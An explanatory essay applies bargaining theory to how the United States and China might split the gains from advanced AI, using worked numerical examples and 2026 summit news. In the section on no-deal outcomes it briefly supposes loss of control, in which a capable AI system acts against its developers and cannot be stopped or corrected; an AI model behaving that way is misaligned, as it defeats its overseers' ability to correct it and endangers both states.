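# What counts as the no-deal outcome when states bargain over the gains from AI

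## The bargain over AI gains and the formula that splits it

In economics, bargaining theory is the study of how two parties divide something they can have only by agreeing. In a house sale, for example, any price between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay leaves both better off. Where the price settles in that range depends largely on what each party would have if the talks failed, so a seller with a second buyer waiting gets a better price.

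Advanced AI may bring enormous wealth and technological power to the companies that develop it and the governments that host them, and some of its dangers would cross borders. If two great powers can do better together than apart, they have gains to divide. How they divide them depends on each state's no-deal outcome, or fallback, which is what it would end up with if they reached no agreement. The two sides in a house sale can usually find out roughly what their fallbacks are, but states bargaining over AI cannot yet do so. A state can therefore get more without offering anything extra if it persuades the other to accept its description of the fallback.

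### What there is to share

Income is the simplest item. One government could pay another directly, give it a share of AI companies' profits, or build power grids and other infrastructure on its territory.

Access to the technology is harder to value because it can take many forms. A leading state could let another use its best models through a monitored connection it can cut at any time. It could hand over models a generation or more behind the frontier, or models that do one job, such as medical diagnosis. It could also supply chips, either for running existing models or, far more generously, for training new ones. This trade already exists on a small scale. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the most advanced AI chip that Chinese buyers could get under US licences in November 2026 was Nvidia's second-tier H200,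 and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported few Chinese orders for it, because China is trying to build its own supply. Access is therefore worth only what the recipient would do with it, and a recipient that wants independence may put a low value on a supply the other side controls.

Security guarantees cover promises of protection, shared defences against missiles or biological weapons, and commitments not to build certain offensive systems. Restraint means not doing something a state could do, such as training the riskiest systems or stealing the other side's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The state that is behind can offer restraint just as well as the state that is ahead, and it may be the most valuable thing it has to offer. In one plausible trade, the leading state gives the other income and access in return for staying out of the race.

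Analysts use "benefit-sharing" for those of these transfers that leave the balance of power roughly unchanged and "power-sharing" for those that shift it. They admit that the line is blurry, since a large and irrevocable stream of money also buys power. The distinction matters for a bargain because a transfer of power today changes what each state could get without a deal tomorrow, which gives one of them a reason to renegotiate. Promises to share are also hard to make credible, because a state that gained an overwhelming lead could stop the transfers without consequence. A partner that foresees this will value the promise at less than the amount promised.

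The parties considered here are the United States and China. Private companies hold much of the technology, especially in the United States, so the governments bargain with what they control, mostly export licences, taxes, military commitments and rules for developers.

### Where the US–China talks stand

The United States and China have so far discussed AI's risks, not how to divide its gains. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry says a first AI dialogue took place that September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

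Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two sides named their talks and added a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which nearly match. The White House text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and sets the next exchange for "by November 2026". The Chinese text calls them an "AI Dialogue" and sets the next exchange for "in November 2026". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up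 AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw some value in the new working groups. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out any move toward global governance.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue held its November exchange. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the Dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks were still due, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China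 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met on 19 November, but press accounts of that meeting do not mention a separate session of the Dialogue or a document from one.

After the leaders talked, Trump told NBC that both sides thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He described much less than the agreement in that article's headline. Bessent then said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce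 Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

Nothing in this record is a binding deal on AI. The two governments are trading concessions only through the Board of Trade, which is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, all of them goods that neither side considers sensitive. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, a bargain over the gains from AI remains hypothetical, so any prediction of its outcome has to start from theory.

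### Nash's formula

The standard tool comes from the mathematician John Nash, who published it in 1950 in a short paper called *The Bargaining Problem*. Call the two parties A and B. Write u_A for how much a proposed agreement is worth to A, and d_A for how much the no-deal outcome is worth to A, with u_B and d_B for the other side. The pair of numbers (d_A, d_B) is the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes the product

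(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

as large as possible, among the agreements that leave neither side below its disagreement value. Each bracket is one party's gain from making the deal.

Nash derived the rule of maximising the product from four conditions that he thought a settlement between rational parties should meet. First, no other available settlement would make one party better off without making another worse off. Second, if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Third, measuring one party's satisfaction on a different scale, as one might switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the settlement. Fourth, removing options they would not have chosen anyway does not change it either. Nash proved that maximising the product is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

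The arithmetic is easy when a deal is worth a fixed total, the parties can cut it anywhere, and each of them values every unit the same. Let the total be 100 and let A receive x, so that B receives 100 − x. The product becomes

(x − d_A)(100 − x − d_B).

Whatever x is, the two brackets add up to 100 − d_A − d_B. That sum is the surplus, meaning what the deal is worth in total minus what the two sides would have without it. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the best x is the one at which A's gain equals B's:

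x − d_A = 100 − x − d_B

x = (100 + d_A − d_B)/2

B gets the rest, (100 − d_A + d_B)/2. Each party gets the value of its fallback plus half the surplus.

Economists have proposed other rules, but the best-known alternative, from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky in 1975, gives the same split in this simple setting as long as neither fallback is worth less than zero. Their rule makes each party's gain proportional to the most it could have hoped to gain. Here that maximum is the whole surplus for both parties, so they gain equally. In the linear case, the argument is therefore mostly about the two numbers that go into the formula rather than the choice of rule.

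### A leader and a follower with 100 units to divide

State A, the leader, is ahead in AI capability, and state B, the follower, is behind. A deal between them is worth 100 units, which combine the income, access, security and restraint described above. This is a simplification, because a security guarantee can't be divided into hundredths, although money can often make up the difference. The example also assumes that both states keep their promises. A state is at zero if it neither gains nor loses anything from AI, and it can fall below zero if a war or a disaster destroys things it already had. All the numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for the United States or China.

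Suppose the no-deal outcome, whatever it is, would leave the leader with 30 and the follower with 10. Without a deal they have 40 between them instead of 100, so the surplus is 60 and each gains 30. The leader ends up with 60 and the follower with 40. This division gives a larger product of gains (30 × 30 = 900) than an even split (20 × 40 = 800) or a 75/25 split in the same three-to-one ratio as the fallbacks (45 × 15 = 675).

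The table shows what happens when the disagreement values change.

| Change to the no-deal outcome | d_A | d_B | Surplus | Leader's share | Follower's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Both lose 10 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Both lose 30 | 0 | −20 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Leader's value rises by 10 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| Follower's value falls by 10 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 65 | 35 |
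| Both values halve | 15 | 5 | 80 | 55 | 45 |

Lowering both disagreement values by the same amount doesn't change what each party gets. In the third row, the extra danger raises the surplus from a deal from 60 to 120, but the follower still gets 40, even though without a deal it would be worse off than if AI had never existed. A worse fallback makes a party keener to settle, but here both parties have become keener by the same amount, so neither gains an advantage.

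The split depends only on the difference between d_A and d_B. Each unit added to that difference moves half a unit from the follower to the leader. The leader therefore gains 5 units whether its own fallback improves by 10 or the follower's worsens by 10. This is an uncomfortable feature of the formula, because it can reward a state for making the other side's fallback worse.

"The same amount" has to mean the same number of units. If a misfortune halves both fallbacks, the leader loses 15 and the follower loses 5, the gap shrinks from 20 to 10, and the split moves to 55/45. Knowing that failure would be bad for both sides is therefore not enough to determine the shares. It is also necessary to know how bad it would be for each side, in units comparable with the gains being divided.

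The cancelling also depends on Nash's assumption that the parties are equally good at bargaining. Economists sometimes relax this assumption by giving one side a larger share of the surplus. If the leader were the better bargainer and took 60 per cent of the surplus, it would get 66 in the starting case and 68 after both sides lost 10 from their fallbacks. A common danger would then help the better bargainer. The effect is small with these numbers, and it is not obvious in advance which of two great powers it would favour, so the rest of the example divides the surplus equally.

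### Four candidates for the no-deal outcome

To use the formula, we need values for d_A and d_B, which depend on what happens if there is no agreement. There are four competing descriptions of that outcome. In an unchecked capability race, each state develops AI as fast as it can, with no agreed limits. In open conflict, the two states fight, perhaps because one attacks the other's AI programme to avoid falling too far behind. In a frozen status quo, each state keeps what it holds today and neither advances. In a shared catastrophe, a disaster harms both states, whichever of them caused it. The main example is loss of control, in which a very capable AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

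In many negotiations, an existing rule determines the no-deal outcome. When Britain and the European Union were negotiating their trade agreement in 2020, both knew that without one they would trade on World Trade Organization terms, and they could look up the tariffs. The tariff side of the US–China talks has something similar in the trade truce, which runs out in January 2027, according to BigGo Finance. But no treaty divides the gains from AI or sets out what either state may do if talks fail.

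History does not settle what the no-deal outcome would be either. The nearest precedent is probably the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not accept it, and a nuclear arms race followed. This offers only limited support for treating the capability race as the no-deal outcome, because it is a single case and an atomic bomb cannot slip out of its makers' control as an AI system might.

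Current events fit more than one description. In the same week of November 2026, the United States tightened its chip controls, as a state in a race would, and the two presidents agreed on human control over military AI, which makes most sense if they also fear stumbling into a war. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction would devastate both countries, but disagreed about how likely one is. Even a shared forecast of where AI is heading would not settle the no-deal outcome, because talks that stall, collapse by accident or end when one side walks away can leave the same two states in quite different positions.

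## Three ways talks can fail and which one sets the split

Suppose a union and a factory owner cannot agree on a wage. The workers may strike for months while the two sides keep talking. A rival firm may bring out a better product and ruin the factory, which leaves nothing to negotiate over. Or the workers may give up and take jobs elsewhere. The workers and the owner end up with different amounts in each case, but Nash's formula takes only one pair of numbers for the no-deal outcome.

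Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explained which pair to use. In a deadlock, like the strike, talks go on without agreement and neither side leaves. In a breakdown, an event that neither side chose ends the talks for good, as the rival's product did. In a walk-out, one side deliberately ends the talks and takes its best alternative. (Usage varies: Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, call a walk-out a breakdown.)

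They answer that the disagreement point is the value of staying in deadlock, including the risk that a breakdown will cut it short. Walking out matters only if it would give a side more than the bargain that side would otherwise get. Economists who study wages have often used the value of walking out as the disagreement point instead. The argument for using deadlock comes from a model of how people haggle.

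### Offers and counter-offers

Nash's 1950 paper leaves out how the two sides negotiate. Ariel Rubinstein modeled this in 1982. In his model, A proposes a division, and B either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counter-offer after a delay. A then has the same choice, and the number of rounds is unlimited. Neither side is bound by its earlier offers. Both prefer a given share now to the same share later.

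*ECO2030* (Osborne 2018) introduces the model to students with a two-round version. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each round of delay reduces the value of whatever they get by a tenth. If B refuses A's opening offer, B makes the final proposal. A gets nothing by turning that down, so B can take all 100. Getting 100 units next round is worth 90 to B today, so A has to offer B 90 at the start and keep 10.

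That result is lopsided because B makes the last offer. If there is no last round, each side only needs to offer the other as much as the other would get by refusing and proposing next. With the same loss from delay, the side that goes first gets 52.6 and the other gets 47.4. The second side accepts because the 52.6 it could get by refusing and proposing next would be worth only 47.4 after the delay. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 50/50.

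The two sides settle at once in this model, so the deadlock never happens. The possibility of deadlock still determines the terms, because each side compares an offer with what it could get by refusing.

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared this model with one in which the parties don't mind waiting but fear a breakdown, because an outside event may end the talks after any refusal. Suppose the leader and the follower have 100 units to divide, and a breakdown would leave them with 30 and 10. If the chance of a breakdown after each refusal is 10 per cent, the leader can open by asking for 61.6 and offering 38.4. A follower that refuses has a 10 per cent chance of ending up with 10 and a 90 per cent chance of making the next proposal, which would give it 41.6. Refusing is therefore worth 38.4 on average, the same as the offer,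 so the follower has no reason to refuse.

If the chance is 1 per cent, the leader gets 60.2, and its share approaches 60 as the chance shrinks further. This is the 60/40 split that Nash's formula gives when the breakdown values are the disagreement point. The 1986 paper showed that both models lead to Nash's solution as the loss from a single refusal becomes negligible, as long as the disagreement point matches the parties' reason for settling. The disagreement point is the value of endless deadlock if they fear delay, or what a breakdown would leave them if they fear that instead.

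### When the option to leave counts

Neither model includes the option to walk out. Adding one changes the split only if walking out is worth more to someone than the deal they would otherwise get. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a woman who would sell her house for anything above £50,000 to a man who would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Now suppose another buyer makes her a fixed offer of £59,000. She can threaten to take it, but the man has no reason to raise his price, because she would be £1,000 worse off if she carried out the threat. If the other offer is £65,000, she would take it over £60,000, so the man has to match it, but he doesn't have to exceed it by more than a penny.

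The rule in Binmore and colleagues' survey has the same form. If neither side would get more by walking out than from the bargain, the option to walk out does not affect the split. If only one side would, it gets exactly what it would get by walking out, and the other side gets the rest. If both would, they reach no agreement, because the deal is too small to give each side as much as it would get by walking out.

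Suppose that deadlock is worth 45 to the leader and 25 to the follower, which gives a split of 60/40. Suppose also that walking out would give the leader 50 and leave the follower with 10. The leader would prefer walking out to endless talks, but it can get 60 by settling, so the split remains 60/40. Putting the walk-out values into Nash's formula would give 70/30, which is 10 units too many for the leader. If walking out were worth 70 to the leader, the leader would get 70 in the settlement, and the follower would accept the remaining 30 because deadlock is worth only 25 to it.

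The harm a walk-out would do to the side left behind makes no difference here. Muthoo imagines a thief who has stolen a million dollars and is bargaining with a corrupt policeman over a bribe. According to the theory, the policeman gets half the money, however long the thief's prison sentence would be, because he would gain nothing by reporting the thief and both of them know it. Likewise, a leader's ability to devastate the follower would not get it better terms if doing so would bring it no profit.

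Laboratory evidence supports the rule. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it against the conventional method of splitting the difference between the walk-out values, and the rule predicted the outcomes better. But volunteers dividing money in a laboratory are in a very different position from governments deciding whether to start a war.

The rule also has a theoretical weakness that matters more for states than for house sellers. In the standard model, a side can leave only just after it has turned down an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. If a side can also leave just after the other has refused its proposal, it can call that proposal final. The theory then no longer gives a single answer, because in some equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing only its own plan) the other side believes the ultimatum, and in others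 it ignores it. *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options* (Ponsati and Sakovics, 1998) found a continuous range of possible outcomes when both sides can leave after a refusal, including some with long delays. Diplomacy doesn't oblige a state to hear one more offer before it attacks, so the rule is a better guide to threats that a state makes openly and carries out slowly than to surprise attacks.

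The walk-out values belong in Nash's formula if each side makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand and they can never resume talks. Bargaining over many rounds fits the United States and China much better, because their leaders meet repeatedly.

### Putting a value on deadlock

In practice, delay is costly and a breakdown is possible at the same time. Binmore and colleagues' survey combines the two in one formula for the disagreement value of side i, where i stands for A or B:

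q_i = λb_i/(λ + ρ_i)

Here q_i is what side i could expect from refusing every offer, and it replaces d_i in Nash's formula. The breakdown outcome is worth b_i to side i. λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of breakdown, so 0.05 means roughly a 5 per cent chance each year. ρ_i (rho) is side i's yearly discount rate, which measures its impatience. A state with a rate of 0.05 values a unit that arrives in a year about 5 per cent less than a unit today.

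The formula averages over all the dates at which a breakdown might come. The chance that it comes in a short interval around time t is λe^(−λt) times the length of the interval, and the present value of b_i received at time t is b_i e^(−ρ_i t). Adding up over all future dates gives λb_i/(λ + ρ_i). If λ and ρ_i are both 0.05, a breakdown outcome worth 40 contributes 20 to the disagreement value, because the breakdown is on average a long way off. If breakdown is very likely to come soon, q_i is close to b_i. If there is no risk of breakdown, q_i is zero, which is the value the survey assigns to a deadlock that lasts forever.

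States do not get zero while they talk, however. They carry on developing AI and earning something from it. The survey notes that in wage talks during a strike, the disagreement values should be what each side receives while the strike lasts. An extension of the formula includes this. Let f_i be the payoff that side i earns each year until the talks end. Then

q_i = (f_i + λb_i)/(λ + ρ_i)

The new term, f_i/(λ + ρ_i), is the present value of a yearly income that a breakdown may stop at any time. The extension assumes that a deal is worth the same 100 units whenever the two sides reach it, and that a deal removes the risk of a breakdown.

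Let both states have a discount rate of 0.05. While talks drag on, the leader earns 2.25 units a year and the follower earns 1.25. With no risk of breakdown, λ is zero and the values are

q_A = 2.25/0.05 = 45

q_B = 1.25/0.05 = 25

The surplus is 30, each side gains 15, and the leader gets 60 and the follower 40.

They settle there because another year of delay would leave both sides worse off by the same amount. The leader would lose 3 units (5 per cent of its 60) but earn 2.25 in the meantime, a net loss of 0.75. The follower would lose 2 units (5 per cent of its 40) and earn 1.25, also a net loss of 0.75. At any other split, one side would lose more from waiting than the other and would have more reason to give way.

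Now add a 5 per cent yearly risk of a breakdown that leaves both states at −100:

q_A = (2.25 − 5)/0.10 = −27.5

q_B = (1.25 − 5)/0.10 = −37.5

The surplus rises from 30 to 165, because a deal now also spares both states the danger. The gap between the disagreement values falls from 20 to 10, and the split moves to 55/45.

The risk of a disaster that would leave both states equally badly off raises the follower's share by 5 units. This is consistent with the earlier result that an equal loss to both sides leaves the shares unchanged, because the risk also reduces the value of the leader's advantage in deadlock. That advantage is the extra unit the leader earns each year, and a breakdown would end it. An extra unit a year is worth 20 if it lasts forever, but only 10 if there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it stops, which gives a split of 55/45. At a yearly risk of 20 per cent it is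 worth 4, and the split is 52/48. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the shares as long as both states end up at the same level, so at the 5 per cent risk the split is still 55/45 if the disaster leaves each state at −1,000 instead of −100.

These calculations give both governments the same discount rate. If the rates differ, the more patient side gets a larger part of the surplus, because Binmore and colleagues weight each side's bargaining power by 1/(λ + ρ_i). Suppose that deadlock is worth nothing to either side, and that the leader's rate is 0.05 and the follower's 0.10. With no risk of breakdown, the leader gets about 67 of the 100 units. With a 5 per cent chance each year of a breakdown that leaves both at zero, the leader gets 60, because the risk of breakdown makes the difference in patience matter less. It is hard to guess which of two great powers would be more patient. Muthoo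 expects poorer countries to be less patient, but the next election could also make an American president impatient.

### Where the AI outcomes fit

The table sorts the candidates for the no-deal outcome by the kind of failure they represent.

| What happens without a deal | Kind of failure | How it affects the split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability race | Deadlock | Through the yearly payoffs, f_A and f_B |
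| Frozen status quo | Deadlock | Through f_A and f_B, with neither side advancing |
| Accidental war | Breakdown | Through its yearly risk, λ, and what it leaves each side, b_A and b_B |
| Loss of control | Breakdown | Through λ, b_A and b_B |
| Deliberate attack | Walk-out | Only if it is worth more to the attacker than the bargain |

A capability race is a deadlock because both states can race without leaving the talks. A state that recalled its negotiators would still be in the race, with the same yearly payoffs and dangers, so leaving the talks does not by itself give it a better alternative. Walking out differs from deadlock only if the state has something else it can do, such as attack the other side's AI programme.

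Accidental war and loss of control are breakdowns because neither government would choose them and either event could end the talks. Binmore and colleagues' survey assumes that a breakdown is better for both sides than staying deadlocked forever, as when two firms give up on a joint venture and find other partners. With AI the order is probably reversed, since a race is bad but a war or loss of control would be worse. The formula still applies because it is an expected value and b_i can be negative.

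The same war can affect the split very differently depending on how it would start. Suppose that a war would leave the leader at −20 and the follower at −100, and that the yearly payoffs are the same as before. If the only way for the war to begin is for the leader to attack, it has no effect. The leader would be giving up 60 to get −20, the follower knows this, and the split remains 60/40. But if the war could begin by accident, with a 5 per cent chance each year, then

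q_A = (2.25 − 1)/0.10 = 12.5

q_B = (1.25 − 5)/0.10 = −37.5

and the split is 75/25. The leader gets 15 units more because of a war it would never choose to start. It therefore has a reason to stress how easily a crisis could get out of hand. The follower has a reason to argue that both governments are firmly in control, at least if it agrees that it would suffer more. If the war would leave both states at −100, the accident risk favours the follower, exactly as in the earlier calculation.

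### When each side chooses its threat

So far the payoffs during a deadlock have been fixed numbers. In reality each state chooses how to act while there is no agreement, and it may do so to influence the bargain. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to cover this choice.

Nash's model has two stages. In the first, each side independently commits to a threat, meaning the action it will take if there is no deal, and the two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second, the two sides bargain and reach the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. Each side chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal and carries it out only if bargaining fails.

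Suppose that each state can threaten either to race or to restrain itself, with these invented values:

| Threats | Leader's value, d_A | Follower's value, d_B | d_A − d_B | Resulting split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 20 | 15 | 5 | 52.5/47.5 |
| Only the leader races | 55 | 5 | 50 | 75/25 |
| Only the follower races | 10 | 50 | −40 | 30/70 |
| Both race | 45 | 25 | 20 | 60/40 |

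The split depends only on the difference d_A − d_B, so the leader wants that difference to be as large as possible and the follower wants it as small as possible. Their interests are completely opposed when they choose threats, even though both gain from reaching a deal.

The leader raises the payoff difference by racing, from 5 to 50 if the follower restrains itself and from −40 to 20 if the follower races, so racing is its better threat either way. The follower lowers the difference by racing, from 5 to −40 if the leader restrains itself and from 50 to 20 if the leader races. So both threaten to race, the disagreement point is (45, 25), and the split is 60/40.

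Because only the difference counts, a side may choose a threat that would hurt itself, as long as the threat would hurt the other side more. If a threat would leave the leader 10 units worse off and the follower 30 units worse off, it widens the gap by 20 and moves 10 units to the leader. This is the biggest difference between Nash's model and the rule for walk-outs. In the story of the thief, a policeman who could commit to reporting the crime could use the prison sentence to demand a bigger bribe. Whether it is fair for a state to profit from such a threat is a separate question.

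### Why commitment matters

Nash's result depends on both sides being bound by their threats. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, describe the games he had in mind as ones in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. If a threat can be revoked, the side that made it can reconsider once talks fail, when carrying it out may only add to the damage. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, regarded this as a built-in difficulty of threats. Carrying one out usually hurts the side that made it, so the victim has reason to doubt it.

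The difficulty doesn't arise in the table above, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and so would race without committing to it in advance. Racing gives the leader 55 instead of 20 if the follower restrains itself, and 45 instead of 10 if the follower races. It gives the follower 50 instead of 15 if the leader restrains itself, and 25 instead of 5 if the leader races.

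The danger of a race can change this. The first three rows stay the same, but the values for a race between both states become the −27.5 and −37.5 calculated earlier, which include a 5 per cent yearly risk of disaster. This assumes, for simplicity, that a state racing alone could be careful and that the danger comes only from competition. In Nash's model, both sides still threaten to race. The difference d_A − d_B is 10 if both race, −40 if only the follower does, and 50 if only the leader does. The leader wants a larger difference and the follower a smaller one, so neither gains by dropping its threat, and the split is 55/45.

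But neither side would want to keep its word. If the leader is racing, the follower gets 5 by holding back and −37.5 by racing too. If the follower is racing, the leader gets 10 by holding back and −27.5 by racing too. Without binding commitments, there are two stable outcomes in which each state makes a definite choice. In both, one state races and the other holds back. If the leader races, the disagreement point is (55, 5) and the split is 75/25. If the follower races, the disagreement point is (10, 50) and the split is 30/70. The payoffs alone do not determine which outcome applies. The leader's share differs by 45 units depending on which side convinces the other that it will not stop.

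States can make their threats more believable. Muthoo describes governments that stir up public opinion before international talks so that backing down will hurt them badly at home. The government with more to lose by backing down then tends to get the better deal. If both governments do this and their demands are incompatible, they may end up in a stalemate that neither wanted. A threat to race is also easier to believe than most, because private companies would carry out much of it for their own profit. Still, a government can go back on a public promise. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and that they have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds.

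Reputation might partly substitute for commitment. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) studies two sides that affect each other's payoffs while they bargain over many periods, as two countries do before they sign a treaty on trade or pollution. If everyone knows that both sides are fully rational, the theory cannot predict how they will divide the surplus, because expectations about future behaviour can support many different divisions. The paper then adds a small chance that either side is stubborn by nature, meaning that it follows a fixed plan of demands and actions whatever the consequences. A rational side can now gain by imitating a stubborn one. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks towards zero, each side can secure almost exactly what Nash's threat model would give it. It does so by asking for that share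 in every period and carrying out Nash's recommended threat while it waits. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in such a long relationship than in Nash's original model.

This only partly supports Nash's case. The result requires that each side can tell from the start which kind of stubborn opponent the other is claiming to be. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, dropped that requirement and found that the outcome can again be indeterminate. The model also lets the two sides sign a contract that settles everything they do afterwards, and no court could enforce such a contract between the United States and China. Until someone removes these limitations, it seems safer to base the disagreement point on what each state would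 do without a deal than on what it says it would do. A race can be the disagreement point if racing is in each state's own interest, which depends on how much an unchecked race would be worth to it.

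## An unchecked capability race as the no-deal outcome

What a race is worth to a state depends on its chance of winning, what the winner gets and what the loser still gets. Winning here means being the first to reach a level of AI that brings a large economic or military advantage. Let p be the leader's chance of winning, W the winner's payoff and L the loser's. On average, the race gives the two states

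d_A = pW + (1 − p)L

d_B = (1 − p)W + pL

Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, and the winner gets 60 and the loser 10. The loser gets something because it can buy services from the winner, copy some of the winner's methods and keep using its own weaker models. The race is then worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 to the leader and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25 to the follower. Deadlock had the same values in the earlier examples, so the surplus is again 30 and the split is 60/40. These numbers leave out the chance that the race ends in war or loss of control.

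Putting the two values into Nash's formula gives a shorter expression:

leader's share = 50 + (p − 0.5)(W − L)

The leader gets half the total, plus its edge in the race multiplied by the difference between winning and losing. If the race is even, or if winning is no better than losing, the split is 50/50.

| Change to the race | d_A | d_B | Surplus | Split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case (p = 0.7, W = 60, L = 10) | 45 | 25 | 30 | 60/40 |
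| Even race (p = 0.5) | 35 | 35 | 30 | 50/50 |
| Bigger lead (p = 0.9) | 55 | 15 | 30 | 70/30 |
| Loser gets 30 | 51 | 39 | 10 | 56/44 |
| Loser gets nothing | 42 | 18 | 40 | 62/38 |
| Loser ends up at −20 | 36 | 4 | 60 | 66/34 |
| Winner gets 80 | 59 | 31 | 10 | 64/36 |

In the starting case, the chance of winning affects the result most. Raising the leader's chance by ten percentage points gives it 5 more units, while raising the loser's payoff by ten units leaves the leader with only 2 fewer. A better payoff for the loser helps the follower because the follower is more likely to lose. Each extra unit adds 0.7 to the follower's fallback and 0.3 to the leader's. But the value of a lead is proportional to the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs, so if the loser does almost as well as the winner, even a large lead adds little to what the leader gets in the bargain.

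### When both states would choose to race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model when two rival countries would each choose to race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They use AGI to mean AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI.

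The model has four quantities. (Here A and B are payoffs, not the names of the states.)

- A is what the first country to develop AGI gets.
- B is what the other country gets, by adopting the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers.

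The table gives the average payoff to one country.

| This country's choice | Other country keeps to the baseline | Other country accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the other country accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels out, because this country will bear the cost anyway. Accelerating then gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is positive whenever it is better to be first. If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also brings on the cost. It pays only if

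(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When this holds, accelerating is each country's dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other does. Both accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is larger than the left-hand side, each country does best by doing what the other does. Mutual acceleration and mutual restraint are then both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each country expects the other to do.

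Suppose A is 60, B is 10 and x is 0.3. The left-hand side is then 0.2 × 50 = 10. If c is 5, a country that accelerates alone gets 40, more than the 35 it would get if both held back, so both accelerate and get 30 each. If c is 20, accelerating alone brings only 25, so mutual restraint is stable, but it still takes some trust. Accelerating improves a country's prospects by 10 whatever the other does, and the country loses 20 by accelerating only if the other would have held back. A country therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

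When each country chooses only once, neither can respond to what the other does. Abraham and colleagues also analysed a version with many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving in each round and both countries earn interim returns until it does. One strategy is to keep to the baseline until the other country accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. Suppose the interim returns are the same at either pace and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. A country that accelerates first has better odds for only one round, which is worth a tenth of 10, or 1 unit. After that both race, and both will bear the cost when AGI arrives. Restraint can therefore last if c is more than 1, whereas with a single choice c had to be more than 10.

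This qualifies the idea that a race is inevitable without a deal. But mutual acceleration is still stable in this version, and restraint depends on each country noticing quickly when the other speeds up. Restraint also gets harder as AGI approaches. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each round, c has to be more than 5 for restraint to hold. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries would need ways to verify each other's pace.

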